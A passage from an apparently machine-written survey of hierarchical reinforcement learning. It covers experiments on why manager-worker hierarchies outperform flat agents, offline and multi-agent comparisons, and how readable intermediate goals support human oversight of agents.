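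With these values the limit is about 2,070 Rε, which is informative if ε is below about 10%, compared with 1% in the single-step case. But the condition is harder to meet, because each possible 10-step behaviour from every state must now have a goal that reproduces it.

The bound counts all differences between states, including those that don't affect the reward. An ant can arrive at the same place in many postures, and a goal that gives only its x and y coordinates can't distinguish them. For such goals, ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Yet these goals worked best in Nachum and colleagues' own experiments, so a large ε does not show that a set of goals is bad.

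The training method for the learned code came from the proof but departs from it in several ways. The theory requires a small error in the worst case, while training reduces the average error over states in the replay buffer. The theory also covers every possible worker policy, but training represents each policy by a recorded sequence of actions. Finally, the worker needs a modified goal reward that depends on the probability of each outcome, which the system can only estimate. The bound is a good reason to try the method, but the evidence that it works comes from the ant experiments.

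## Controlled experiments on what the hierarchy contributes

A hierarchical agent usually differs from the flat agent it beats in several ways. It acts on two timescales, chooses among goals instead of joint movements, and often has more networks. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested these features separately on simulated robot tasks. They traced most of the advantage to better exploration and built flat agents that did nearly as well as the hierarchical ones.

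### Why a flat policy can be enough in theory

When an agent observes the full state of its environment, some flat policy does at least as well as any hierarchy. Suppose a hierarchical robot turns left at a junction when its goal is the kitchen and right when it is the hall. The state already contains everything that affects what happens next, so the expected return of one turn is at least as high as that of the other. A flat policy can always take that turn, and the same argument applies in every other state. The argument fails if the agent cannot observe part of the state, because a goal can then carry information that the current observation lacks.

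This shows that a good flat policy exists, but not that an agent can find it. Klissarov and colleagues compare the problem to programming. Assembly language gives the most control over a machine, so a programmer with unlimited time might prefer it, but most large software projects would be infeasible without higher-level languages. A hierarchy likewise tends to give up some performance in return for faster learning. A robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors can skip the details of motor control, but the skill may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. An agent that has to discover its own skills also spends time finding them, so the hierarchy is worthwhile only if the agent uses it for long enough.

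### Four hypotheses

Nachum and colleagues sorted the usual arguments for hierarchy into four hypotheses. Two are about the longer timescale of the manager's decisions. The other two, which they call "semantic", are about goals being more meaningful than joint movements.

| | Training | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Longer timescale | The manager makes fewer decisions per run, so information about rewards reaches early decisions sooner | The agent keeps to one course for several steps, so it covers more ground |
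| Meaningful actions | The value of moving two units north is easier to learn than the value of a set of joint forces | Random changes to a destination produce more useful variety than random changes to joint forces |

A random walk on a line illustrates the argument that longer timescales help exploration. An agent that takes 100 steps, each randomly left or right, typically ends about 10 steps from its start. If it picks a new random direction only every ten steps, it typically ends about 32 steps away.

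The test robot was the simulated ant from HIRO's experiments. Two of the four tasks, *AntMaze* and *AntPush*, were versions of HIRO's *Maze* and *Push* tasks. In the other two, the ant had to push a small block to a target, either in the open (*AntBlock*) or through a maze (*AntBlockMaze*). Every goal was a change in the ant's x and y position. Hierarchical methods could do well on these tasks, and HIRO did best, while flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

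### Separating the two horizons

In HIRO, the goal horizon c sets both the length of the stretches of experience from which the manager learns and how long the agent keeps a goal while collecting that experience. Nachum and colleagues used two separate parameters for these, both normally set to 10.

The training horizon mattered most in *AntMaze* and *AntPush*, where the manager needed to learn from stretches longer than one step. Making the stretches longer still had no clear benefit. The exploration horizon had no visible effect in *AntMaze*, but on the other three tasks the ant tended to do better when it kept each goal for longer.

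Even when the manager changed its goal at every step, the ant often made progress that the flat agents had not made. FeUdal Networks had also kept much of its advantage with a one-step horizon. Keeping goals for longer helped, but it could not explain the whole gap between the hierarchical and flat agents.

### A flat agent with borrowed experience

The next experiment separated exploration from training. Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, using data that was 70% the shadow agent's own experience and 30% HIRO's. HIRO should still have done better if goals make learning easier, but the shadow agent should have caught up if HIRO's main advantage was in finding useful experience.

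They also gave the shadow agent *multi-step rewards*. With three steps, it adds up three real rewards before relying on an estimate, so each update carries information about a distant charger back three cells instead of one.

The shadow agent did best with three-step rewards, roughly matching HIRO on three tasks and falling slightly short in *AntMaze*. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but no borrowed experience made almost no progress, so multi-step rewards were not enough by themselves.

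One weakness of this test is that HIRO's records included complete solutions once it could solve a task. The shadow agent may have benefited from these solutions as well as from wider exploration.

### Two flat ways to explore

Nachum and colleagues then removed the hierarchy altogether and tried two flat methods, both with three-step rewards.

*Explore & Exploit* has two agents that share their experience. One learns from the task reward, and the other learns to reach randomly chosen goals. Every few steps the system picks which agent acts next, choosing the task agent 80% of the time. *Switching Ensemble* has five agents that all learn from the task reward, and a random one takes over every few steps.

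*Explore & Exploit* matched the hierarchy on every task except *AntBlockMaze*, and *Switching Ensemble* matched it on every task except *AntPush*. So on each of the four tasks, at least one flat method did as well as the hierarchy. Letting an agent act for several steps was almost always better than switching agents at every step.

The goal-reaching agent in *Explore & Exploit* is in effect a feudal worker under strict reward hiding, except that no manager chooses its goals. *Switching Ensemble* hides nothing from its agents, so hiding the task reward was only one way to get varied behaviour on these tasks.

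One structural feature, the use of separate networks, did matter. HIRO did worse when Nachum and colleagues merged the networks for its two levels into one network with several outputs. *Explore & Exploit* was about as sensitive to this change, and *Switching Ensemble* also did better with separate networks. So although no agent set goals for another in the successful flat methods, each method still contained several separate policies.

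Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusions to the designs and tasks they tried. They used a fixed goal horizon and did not test whether a hierarchy helps when an agent moves to a new task, which is where Dayan and Hinton expected the largest benefit. They also note that harder environments or rarer rewards might require other ways of exploring.

### A similar result in NetHack

In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a very different setting, the dungeon game *NetHack*. Their manager sets the weights of five rewards instead of naming a place to reach, and the worker learns to maximise the weighted sum. The rewards are for revealing new parts of the map, returning to an earlier dungeon level, wearing better armour, eating and gaining experience points.

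The first of these is also the task reward, so the manager sets how much of it the worker receives and can change that share during a game. FeUdal Networks fixes the share for a whole training run.

The flat baseline was PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, trained both with and without extra rewards at fixed weights. Over 40 billion steps and five runs, the hierarchy learned more slowly at first, overtook the other methods at around 5 billion steps and finished with the highest score. PPO without extra rewards seemed to head straight down the dungeon and entered an early side branch in fewer than half of its games, while the hierarchical agent regularly explored both branches.

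Matthews and colleagues varied the discount factors to test whether the manager helped by planning further ahead. PPO improved as its discount factor rose to 0.9995, so distant rewards matter in this game. But changing the manager's discount factor had little effect. The hierarchy beat PPO at 0.9995 even when the manager's discount factor was close to 0.99.

The worker's discount factor stayed at 0.999 throughout, so the worker could take fairly distant rewards into account itself. This is good evidence that the hierarchy did not depend on a far-sighted manager. The evidence that the hierarchy performed better because it explored better is less direct. Adding more reward functions generally improved the hierarchy, which fits that explanation. But Matthews and colleagues could not feasibly test every fixed combination of rewards with PPO, so a better-tuned flat agent might narrow the gap.

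### Long tasks where exploration cannot help

In both studies the agents collected their own experience. In offline training, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot explore. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that hierarchical methods have also outperformed flat ones in this setting, so better exploration cannot be the only benefit of hierarchy.

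In their study of very large datasets, Park and colleagues also trained offline, and tested longer value updates and two-level policies separately and together. The table gives average success rates, in percent, after training on 100 million recorded steps. The tasks are moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving button puzzles of two sizes, and walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze.

| Method | Policy | Steps per value update | Cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
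|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | Flat | No values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Hierarchical flow BC | Two levels | No values | 26 | 6 | 4 | 27 |
| SAC+BC | Flat | 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 36 |
| n-step SAC+BC | Flat | 25 or 50 | 0 | 71 | 21 | 91 |
| HIQL | Two levels | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 76 |
| SHARSA | Two levels | 25 or 50 | 36 | 96 | 64 | 53 |

The two SAC+BC methods use the same networks and differ only in how far ahead they look. Looking further ahead raised the success rate from 19% to 71% on the smaller puzzle and from 36% to 91% in the maze, but had no effect on the cube tasks.

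The two flow BC methods imitate the recorded behaviour without learning values. Adding a second level raised success on the cubes from 0% to 26%. Neither method explores or learns from reward, so this gain must come from making the policy itself easier to learn. In the ant experiments, Nachum and colleagues had found no such benefit beyond what multi-step rewards could provide.

Park and colleagues' explanation resembles Dayan and Hinton's argument for information hiding. The correct arm movement for a goal hundreds of steps away may depend on the layout of the whole environment. A worker that receives only a nearby subgoal, not the final goal, needs to learn a much simpler relationship between goal and movement.

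On the cubes, SHARSA's average success rate fell to 21% with a billion steps of data. It reached one of the five test arrangements 99% of the time and each of the others at most 6% of the time.

### Turning a hierarchy back into one policy

Zhou and Kao asked what a flat policy would need to match HIQL, which learns one value function and derives both a manager and a worker from it.

Part of HIQL's advantage comes from comparing actions over short distances. Suppose reaching a target earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Moving from 10 steps away to 9 raises the value by about 0.009. Moving from 500 steps away to 499 raises it by about 0.00007, which a small error in the value network can easily hide. HIQL's worker only has to compare progress towards a nearby subgoal, where the differences in value are larger.

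To test this explanation, Zhou and Kao trained a flat policy using the manager's subgoals to judge each action. The policy succeeded 55% of the time in a large ant maze, compared with 16% for an ordinary flat method and 90% for HIQL without its learned code for subgoals. Clearer comparisons between actions therefore accounted for only about half of the gap between the ordinary flat method and HIQL.

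They traced much of the rest to the training data. HIQL's worker trains on goals that the recorded agent reached a few steps later, so the recorded actions are usually good ways to reach them. Their flat policy had trained on subgoals the manager generated, and the recorded actions were often worse ways to reach those.

Their own method, SAW, uses both advantages. It first trains a worker on nearby recorded goals, then trains a flat policy to copy the worker's actions. The flat policy receives the final goal g, while the worker receives an intermediate state w from the recordings. Each example has the weight

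exp(β [V(w, g) − V(s, g)])

where s is the current state, V is the estimated value of being in a state when the final goal is g, and β sets how strongly the weights differ. With β at 1, an intermediate state that raises the value by 2 gets a weight of about 7.4, and one that lowers it by 1 gets about 0.37. The flat policy therefore mostly copies actions that lead towards the final goal. A second term trains it directly on recorded actions that look good for that goal. After training, SAW no longer needs the worker, and it never needs a manager.

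Zhou and Kao compared SAW with HIQL and other methods on 20 datasets. SAW succeeded 35% of the time in the giant humanoid maze, compared with 12% for HIQL, and 73% of the time in the giant ant maze, compared with 65%. The two were about equal in the smaller ant and humanoid mazes. SAW also did better on a task with drawers, windows and buttons (63% compared with 38%), but the two were about equal when learning that task from images.

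A hierarchy may thus be useful for training a policy but unnecessary for running it. However, flattening the hierarchy makes the finished agent harder to oversee, because it no longer produces intermediate goals that a person could check.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Task type alone does not explain the results. *HiQC*, the system in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026), combines a hierarchy with a worker that carries out several actions at a time. Its advantage was mostly in long navigation tasks, and its results were mixed on tasks that involved moving objects. Park and colleagues found almost the reverse. A flat agent did best in their maze, and only two-level policies had any success with the cubes.

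The choice of flat method explains some of this. In the *Hierarchical Action Chunking* experiments, three flat methods failed almost completely in giant mazes. Two of them, GCBC and GCIQL, also failed in Zhou and Kao's giant maze for a simple moving point, with success rates of 1% and 0%. But two other flat methods, SAW and QRL, both reached 68% in that maze, while HIQL reached 46%. The failures of GCBC and GCIQL are therefore weak evidence about flat policies in general.

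The amount of data can even reverse the ranking. Double SHARSA is a version of SHARSA that also learns values for its worker. In Park and colleagues' humanoid maze, it and the flat n-step method had these success rates:

| Recorded steps | Flat n-step SAC+BC | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 53% |
| 10 million | 82% | 85% |
| 100 million | 91% | 68% |

The hierarchy did far better than the flat method with little data, but the flat method did better with a lot of data. Park and colleagues tuned both methods on their largest dataset, which may have put the flat method at a disadvantage on the smallest. A different flat method, CRL, succeeded 40% of the time with 1 million steps. Still, an experiment at a single dataset size could have supported either conclusion, depending on the size.

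In both the ant and cube experiments, looking several steps ahead helped, although it was not enough for the cubes. The experiments gave different results on whether a hierarchy makes a policy easier to learn, probably because the tasks differ. An ant that needs to reach one place, or push something there, has a much simpler choice of goals than an arm that must arrange eight cubes. The offline agents also have to learn to reach many different final states from recordings that were not made with any of those states as the goal.

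### One manager, several workers

The experiments described so far each involve a single body. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, studied a manager with several workers that act at once. In their system, FMH, only the manager learns from the task reward, and each worker is rewarded for reaching the goal the manager sends it, whereas the usual approach gives every member of a team the same reward.

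A small game shows how a manager can help. Two players each choose A or B and score a point only if their choices differ. If they choose at the same time, they have no obvious way to coordinate. If one player acts as manager and first promises to reward the other for choosing A, the other will choose A and the manager can safely choose B.

In the main task, a speaker sees which coloured landmark each listener should reach, but it cannot see the listeners or move. The listeners can move but do not know their targets. No agent observes the full state, so the argument that a flat policy is always enough does not apply to any single agent. FMH makes the speaker the manager. Each message assigns a landmark to a listener, and the listener's reward depends on its distance from that landmark, even if the speaker chose the wrong one.

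Ahilan and Dayan compared FMH with two methods that give all agents the same reward. DDPG trains each agent on its own observations. MADDPG also lets the part of each agent that estimates values use everyone's observations and actions during training. They also measured the reward for simply moving to the middle of the landmarks. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Moving to the middle |
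|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

On the easiest version, MADDPG did as well as FMH and learned in less than half the time. FMH's advantage appeared as the task grew. With ten listeners and a shared reward, each listener's movements account for only a small part of its reward. Under FMH, a listener's reward depends on its own distance from its assigned landmark.

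Keeping goals for longer mattered here too. The speaker normally repeated each message for eight steps of a 25-step run. When it could change its message at every step, FMH did only about as well as MADDPG, but repeating each message even once improved FMH greatly. Repeating messages did not help MADDPG. Training the workers before the manager also helped FMH, but it beat both alternatives even without this.

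This comparison does not isolate the effect of separate rewards. Ahilan and Dayan built the meaning of each message into FMH, whereas the agents in the other two systems had to develop a shared code. A fairer test would give all three systems messages with the same predefined meanings.

In a second task, three workers had to cover three targets and avoid three decoys, and only the manager could tell the targets from the decoys. By the end of a run, FMH covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and agents trained with the other two methods collided more than four times as often.

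The collision result comes from a deliberate exception to strict reward hiding. Each FMH worker received a penalty for its own collisions as well as its goal reward, and the manager received neither. A worker could therefore learn to avoid collisions without instruction from the manager. In the other systems, all the agents shared the penalty, which made it harder for each one to learn which collisions it had caused.

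## What people can read from a learned goal

An overseer can inspect the intermediate goals that a hierarchical agent sets as it runs, as well as its actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists hierarchical policies among those that are "inherently understandable", meaning that a person can explain each decision by looking at the policy itself. But researchers developed hierarchical methods to improve performance, and only 12 of the 20 hierarchical works in the survey focus on interpretability. When both levels are neural networks, a person who understands the goals still can't interpret the network that the worker uses to pursue them.

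Whether a goal helps a person predict the worker's behaviour depends on three properties. A goal is *readable* if the person can tell what it describes, *accurate* if the worker achieves it, and *complete* if it covers everything the person cares about in the worker's behaviour. "Go to the far door" is readable, and it is accurate if the robot goes there, but it is incomplete if the robot might scrape along the wall on the way.

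### Two ways to inspect a direction

A goal in FeUdal Networks is a list of numbers that gives a direction in a learned space. Vezhnevets and colleagues used two methods to find out what these goals meant.

"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" matches each goal in *Montezuma's Revenge* to the later state whose direction from the current state is closest to the goal, then counts how often each frame is picked. The matches clustered at a few useful waypoints on the way to the key.

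Suppose the agent is at (0, 0) with the goal (1, 0), and later passes through (2, 1), (3, 4) and (−1, 2). The cosine similarities between the goal and the displacements to these points are 0.89, 0.6 and −0.45, so the method picks the frame at (2, 1). If the agent had never passed through that point, the method would have picked (3, 4), which fits the goal much less well. The method always picks some frame, even when the worker has ignored the goal, and it can be used only once the later frames have been recorded.

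*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* tested how a goal affects the worker in *Seaquest*, a game where the player steers a submarine. The researchers recorded the manager's goals during play, picked one at random and gave it to the worker for a whole game, then averaged the submarine's positions into a heat map. The submarine stayed in different areas under different goals, and under one goal it swam up for air. In the water maze, they held random goals fixed for 200 steps and plotted the different paths that resulted.

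The second method is closer to Dayan and Hinton's view that a command's meaning is its influence on the worker's choices. It is also better evidence, because the researchers changed the goal themselves. But the manager in FeUdal Networks normally sets a new goal at every step, so a worker given the same goal for a whole game is in an unusual situation. A heat map also leaves out the order of the submarine's moves and how it reacts to an enemy.

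### How Director works

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes Director, a feudal agent that learns from images and can turn its goals back into pictures. Director has a world model, a manager, a worker and a network that compresses goals, and all four train at the same time.

The *world model* summarises what the agent has observed as a state s of 1,024 numbers. One network updates s from the previous state, the last action and the new image. Another predicts the next state without the image, a third reconstructs the image from s, and a fourth predicts the task reward. Training reduces the errors in the reconstructed image and the predicted reward, and keeps the states easy to predict.

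Both policies are then trained on imagined sequences of 16 steps. The current manager and worker generate these sequences, so the manager does not learn from an outdated worker's behaviour, and Director does not need HIRO's relabelling.

Choosing 1,024 numbers at once would be difficult for the manager, so a *goal autoencoder* compresses each state into a short code, z. The code consists of eight symbols, each with eight possible values, which gives 8⁸ or about 16.8 million codes. A decoder turns the code back into a full state. Training minimises

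‖dec(z) − s‖² + β KL[enc(z | s) ‖ p(z)]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the encoder when its choice of codes is far from a uniform distribution, p(z), which encourages it to use all the codes. β sets the balance between the two.

Every eight steps, the manager picks a code, and the decoder turns it into a goal state. The manager earns the task reward plus a smaller bonus when the agent enters states that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, because such states are usually unfamiliar. It can set goals more than eight steps away and often learns to pick the most distant ones the worker can reach.

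The *worker* receives s and g and earns

r = g·s′ / m², where m = max(|g|, |s′|)

and s′ is the next state. If g is (2, 0), the worker earns 1 at (2, 0) but only 0.5 at (1, 0) or (4, 0). Plain cosine similarity would give 1 in all three cases. Director therefore rewards the worker for matching a point in the learned space, whereas FeUdal Networks rewards it for moving in a direction.

The worker earns no task reward, but its inputs may contain information about that reward because they come from a world model trained partly to predict it. The worker has no incentive to use this information unless it helps with the goal. Hafner's 2022 summary for Google, also called *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, describes the worker as having no knowledge of the task, which is slightly too strong.

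### What Director achieved

The main test was a harder version of the ant maze. HIRO's ant received its own coordinates and frequent rewards based on distance. Director's ant had a first-person camera and sensors on its body, and it earned reward only while touching the target. Director learned to reach the target reliably in all four mazes. Dreamer, a flat agent with the same kind of world model, succeeded only in the smallest. Plan2Explore, a flat agent with an exploration bonus, did not master even that one because its chaotic movements often flipped the robot over.

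In another set of tasks, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order and received no reward until it completed the sequence. Director solved the versions with three, four, five and six pads. Plan2Explore did well with three, earned some reward with four and failed completely with six. Each result comes from five runs.

Much of Director's advantage seems to come from exploring through goals, as in the earlier experiments on HIRO. In an ant maze, Director needed the manager's exploration bonus to succeed. Giving the worker a bonus as well made results worse because the ant's leg movements became too chaotic.

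Hafner and colleagues also tested a worker that earned task reward, at half the weight of its goal reward. The worker with only goal reward learned a wide range of standard tasks but did not always match Dreamer. With task reward added, it matched Dreamer on these tasks and had a higher median score on 55 Atari games. Hiding task reward from the worker entirely therefore worked but reduced performance somewhat, as it had in FeUdal Networks.

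### Goals as pictures

The world model can reconstruct an image from any state, so it can turn the manager's goals into pictures. In one ant maze, the pictures showed a purple wall, then the target, then the brown wall behind it. The manager set fewer of these intermediate goals later in training, because the worker could by then reach more distant ones. In *Crafter*, a survival game, the pictures showed an inventory with more wood and stone, and at nightfall a cave or small island where the player could hide.

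The pictures for walking robots are harder to interpret. For a two-legged robot called Walker, the manager set a forward-leaning pose with both feet off the ground and a shifting floor pattern. For a humanoid, it set an upright, stretched pose with open arms, and the worker responded by jumping forward energetically. The pose is easy to describe, but few people would predict jumping from it.

In *Pong*, the manager's goal was just a screen with a higher score, and the worker achieved it by outplaying its opponent. This goal is readable and accurate, but a person would learn almost nothing from it about where the paddle will go. It also leaves the task less hidden from the worker, which receives no task reward but is given a picture of success at the task.

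Hafner and colleagues warn that a goal's 1,024 numbers may specify a velocity, which its picture cannot show because it is a single still frame. The researchers think Walker's manager probably also set a high forward speed. An overseer who saw only the picture might mistake a command to run for a command to lean.

A picture can also contain details that don't affect the worker. In a 3D game, the worker reached the balloons shown in its goals whatever the wall texture, so it had learned to ignore parts of the picture it could not achieve. The goal reward may help with this. Hafner and colleagues found that rewards based on distance worked much worse, and suggest that this is because, under their own reward, the worker can ignore any of the goal's numbers that are set to zero.

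The short code seems to help keep the pictures meaningful. In a version where the manager chose all 1,024 numbers directly, performance collapsed on some tasks with rare rewards, and the decoded goals were uninterpretable. A decoder can produce a picture from any numbers, but the picture may not make sense if those numbers are unlike any state the agent has been in.

This evidence comes from example episodes that the researchers interpreted themselves. They did not test whether other people would interpret the pictures the same way or could use them to predict the worker's movements. For oversight, they claim only that the pictures may help people audit failures afterwards and, in some situations, may let an observer intervene.

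Researchers still use this technique. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a high-level planner searches for a sequence of predicted states that leads to the final goal, and a low-level planner looks for actions that reach the first of them. The predicted states are latent, and a decoder turns them into images for people to view.

### Measurements, symbols and words

Designers can also start with goals that people already understand. HIRO, for example, uses raw states as goals, so a person can compare a target position with the robot's actual position. A long list of joint angles is harder to interpret, and someone has to choose which measurements to include in the goal.

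Symbolic goals describe a situation as a set of conditions that are each true or false. *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) uses them for a simulated robot arm that moves blocks. The conditions include whether two blocks are close together, whether one is above another, and whether the arm is holding a block. A conventional planning program acts as the manager and breaks the task into steps such as "pick up red" and "put red near green". The worker learns by trial and error to reach the situation each step calls for.

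This system completed between 90% and 100% of attempts on eight tasks. A flat agent with the same symbolic goals completed 80% on one task and at most 30% on the others. A person can read the plan before the robot moves, and can add or reorder steps, though Prakash and colleagues have not yet tested this with people. An expert has to define the conditions, and the program needs to know where each block is. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (2023) presents a feudal method meant to reduce this work by learning its own discrete, interpretable goals while it learns to act.

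Language can express far more than a fixed set of conditions, but the system has to learn how words relate to actions. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023) gathered data from pairs of people playing a 3D game, in which one person typed instructions and the other carried them out. To reach an apple behind a gate, the player had to find an object of the right colour and place it on a sensor.

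The researchers trained the worker to imitate the people who followed instructions, then froze it. The manager learned partly by imitating the people who gave instructions and partly from the task reward, and it issued a new instruction every eight steps. This system learned both easy and hard versions of the task, while a flat agent with the same data learned only the easy ones. Training the manager on imitation alone or reward alone failed.

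Freezing the worker helps keep the language readable. If both levels had continued to learn from reward, they could have turned ordinary words into a private code. With a frozen worker, the manager has to use commands as the worker learned them from people. However, it can still learn to exploit the worker's quirks. If "move back" happened to make the worker turn towards a key, the task reward would reinforce using the command for that purpose. Training the manager to imitate human instructions makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

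Some instructions, especially "Drop it", were more common on the hard tasks. Ahuja and colleagues think the manager may have used "Drop it" to correct the worker's mistakes. An overseer could use a log of such instructions to see where the worker tends to fail.

| Kind of goal | What a reader can check | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-state | Whether the worker reached the stated position or posture | Someone must choose the measurements, and long lists are hard to read |
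| Latent | A matching frame or decoded picture, and how the worker behaves under the goal | Interpretation needs extra tools, which can miss part of the goal |
| Symbolic | Whether each condition is true | Experts must usually define the conditions, and anything they leave out goes unchecked |
| Language | Whether the worker did what the words normally mean | Tying words to actions takes human data, and words leave out visual detail |

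Restricting the manager to readable goals can also lower performance because, as Nachum and colleagues showed, the choice of goals limits the behaviour the manager can command. None of these formats reveals why the manager chose a particular goal. Klissarov and colleagues point out that methods that pick subgoals from recorded data offer little insight into why they chose a state or how it affects the learned policy.

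### Telling people the manager's goals

Fernandes and Sardinha studied the use of an agent's goals while working alongside it, as opposed to inspecting it in a laboratory. They used *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and serve soup together.

Their agent uses an adaptation of FeUdal Networks from *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, by Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025). The manager chooses among 12 subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser", including one for waiting or unknown activity. The worker earns 1 for completing its subtask and loses 1 for doing something else, with small extra rewards for efficiency. Only the manager learns from the 20 points the team earns for each soup. In the original study, teams of a person and this agent scored over 18% more than teams with the comparison agents, and people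 trusted it more. Participants were not told which subtask the agent had chosen.

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) told some players what the agent was about to do. They used the original workers with a new manager and analysed results from 38 people, most of them experienced gamers. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 saw text such as "Now I'll serve soup", and 10 heard the same kind of message. Each person played four 80-second games. The researchers measured scores, asked about workload after each game, and asked at the end what people thought of the agent.

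Explanations did not clearly improve performance. The average score was 125 without them and 114 with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who received explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points per game compared with 4.6, but this was not significant either. Text and speech led to similar scores and workloads. The study was too small to detect anything but large effects, so explanations may still make a difference.

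On a seven-point scale of their bond with the agent as a teammate, people who heard explanations averaged 3.2, compared with 4.3 for those who read them as text and 4.7 for those who got none. Of the 13 measures, only this one passed the strict threshold the researchers set to allow for testing so many.

Participants' comments suggest a reason. One person in the text group noticed that, in the last two games, the agent kept announcing one task and then doing another. The manager chose a subtask at every step, ten times a second, while the messages came at least six seconds apart, so a message could be correct when it appeared and out of date a moment later. Fernandes and Sardinha believe that speech made people expect a partner that would keep to its plans. Some people in the text group did not notice the messages until late in the experiment, which may have spared them disappointment when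 the agent switched tasks.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The spoken group was small, and the computer voice varied in quality between browsers, which could also have lowered the ratings. The researchers suggest having the manager commit to each subtask for longer. That would make its messages more useful for planning, but the agent would react more slowly when its partner did something unexpected.

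The study did not ask people to predict the agent's next move. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats predicting an agent's next action and identifying its goal as separate tests of an explanation. A person could pass one and fail the other. With the *Pong* goal, for example, a person could easily see what the agent is aiming for and still not know how it will move next.

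Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether 100 people could identify an agent's goal from an explanation. They trained flat agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man* with four different goals, including losing a life as fast as possible, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. People who saw videos of the agent in similar situations during training answered correctly 53% of the time. Descriptions of expected future rewards led to 35% correct answers, mostly because negative rewards revealed the agent trained to lose a life. A description of the next action led to 29%, and a map of the parts of the screen that influenced that action led to 23%.

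People were often overconfident, and how well they thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. The agents in this study had no manager whose goals people could read, so the scores don't apply directly to feudal systems. But the result is a reason to distrust people's reports that they understand a goal as evidence that it is interpretable.

Subgoals may also help people catch mistakes. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022), people played games with advice from a system that sometimes recommended poor moves. Those given subgoal-based explanations avoided more of the bad advice than those given only recommendations or a different kind of explanation. These players made every move themselves and could reject a suggestion that did not fit the subgoal, whereas in *Overcooked* the worker acted for itself and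 its partner could only react.

### From a readable goal to a prediction

A robot that writes a plan in words before it acts can fail to follow it, so a readable plan can be an inaccurate guide to what the robot will do. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Do What You Say* that their robot model's written plans were 100% correct on familiar tasks, and that most failures came from actions that did not carry out the plan. For example, a robot might plan to pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese. The researchers had the model propose several sequences of actions, simulated the results, and used another model to choose the sequence whose result best matched the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks.

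A match between goal and behaviour does not prove that the goal caused the behaviour. If a table holds one cup and one obvious place to put it, a robot may do the right thing without using its instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues therefore argue in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) that task success alone cannot show that a robot follows instructions. In the systems they studied, changing the instruction affected performance, but the instruction only weakly influenced the choice of action. They propose testing whether a robot follows a new, valid instruction even when the scene favours a different action.

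Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about driving models that explain their decisions in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. A model's explanation may match its manoeuvre even though it chose the manoeuvre for other reasons. They compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 examples, and found that its predicted path often improved even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. A stricter test is to overwrite the stated decision, such as by replacing "keep lane" with "turn right", and see whether the car turns.

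Feudal systems suit this test because the worker receives the goal as a separate input. Holding a goal fixed in *Seaquest* was a simple version of the test. But the worker also receives the state, so it can learn behavior that overrides the goal in some situations. Researchers therefore need to test the goal in the situations that matter.

Even a goal that passes this test may be incomplete. One block task was to move two blocks apart, and its symbolic goal was that the blocks no longer be close together. The flat agent succeeded 80% of the time, but Prakash and colleagues noticed that it did so by knocking a block off the table. The hierarchical agent picked up a block and moved it gently, although its goal did not require gentleness either. Both agents satisfied the readable goal, so the problem did not show in the success rate.

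## Supervising a hierarchy one level at a time

Prakash and colleagues found out about the block on the floor by examining the agent's behavior as well as its success rate. Nobody can do that for every run of an agent that takes thousands of steps. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ask how people who can judge only short outputs could still train a system that produces long ones, a problem known as *scalable oversight*.

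### Judging 1,000 steps in pieces

Suppose an agent works for 1,000 steps, and its manager sets 10 goals of 100 steps each. A person who can reliably judge at most 100 steps cannot rate the whole run, but can rate any one of the 100-step stretches. They can also judge the manager's plan, because it is only 10 goals long. Yan and Lipton's main example is writing an essay, where the manager picks the arguments and the worker writes each one out.

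The person gives each step a rating between 0 and 1, and the system tries to maximise the total. A worker trained only on the ratings for its own stretch might earn a high score and leave the system in a hopeless position, for example with an eloquent paragraph that makes the next argument impossible. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus, κ, for finishing at the goal:

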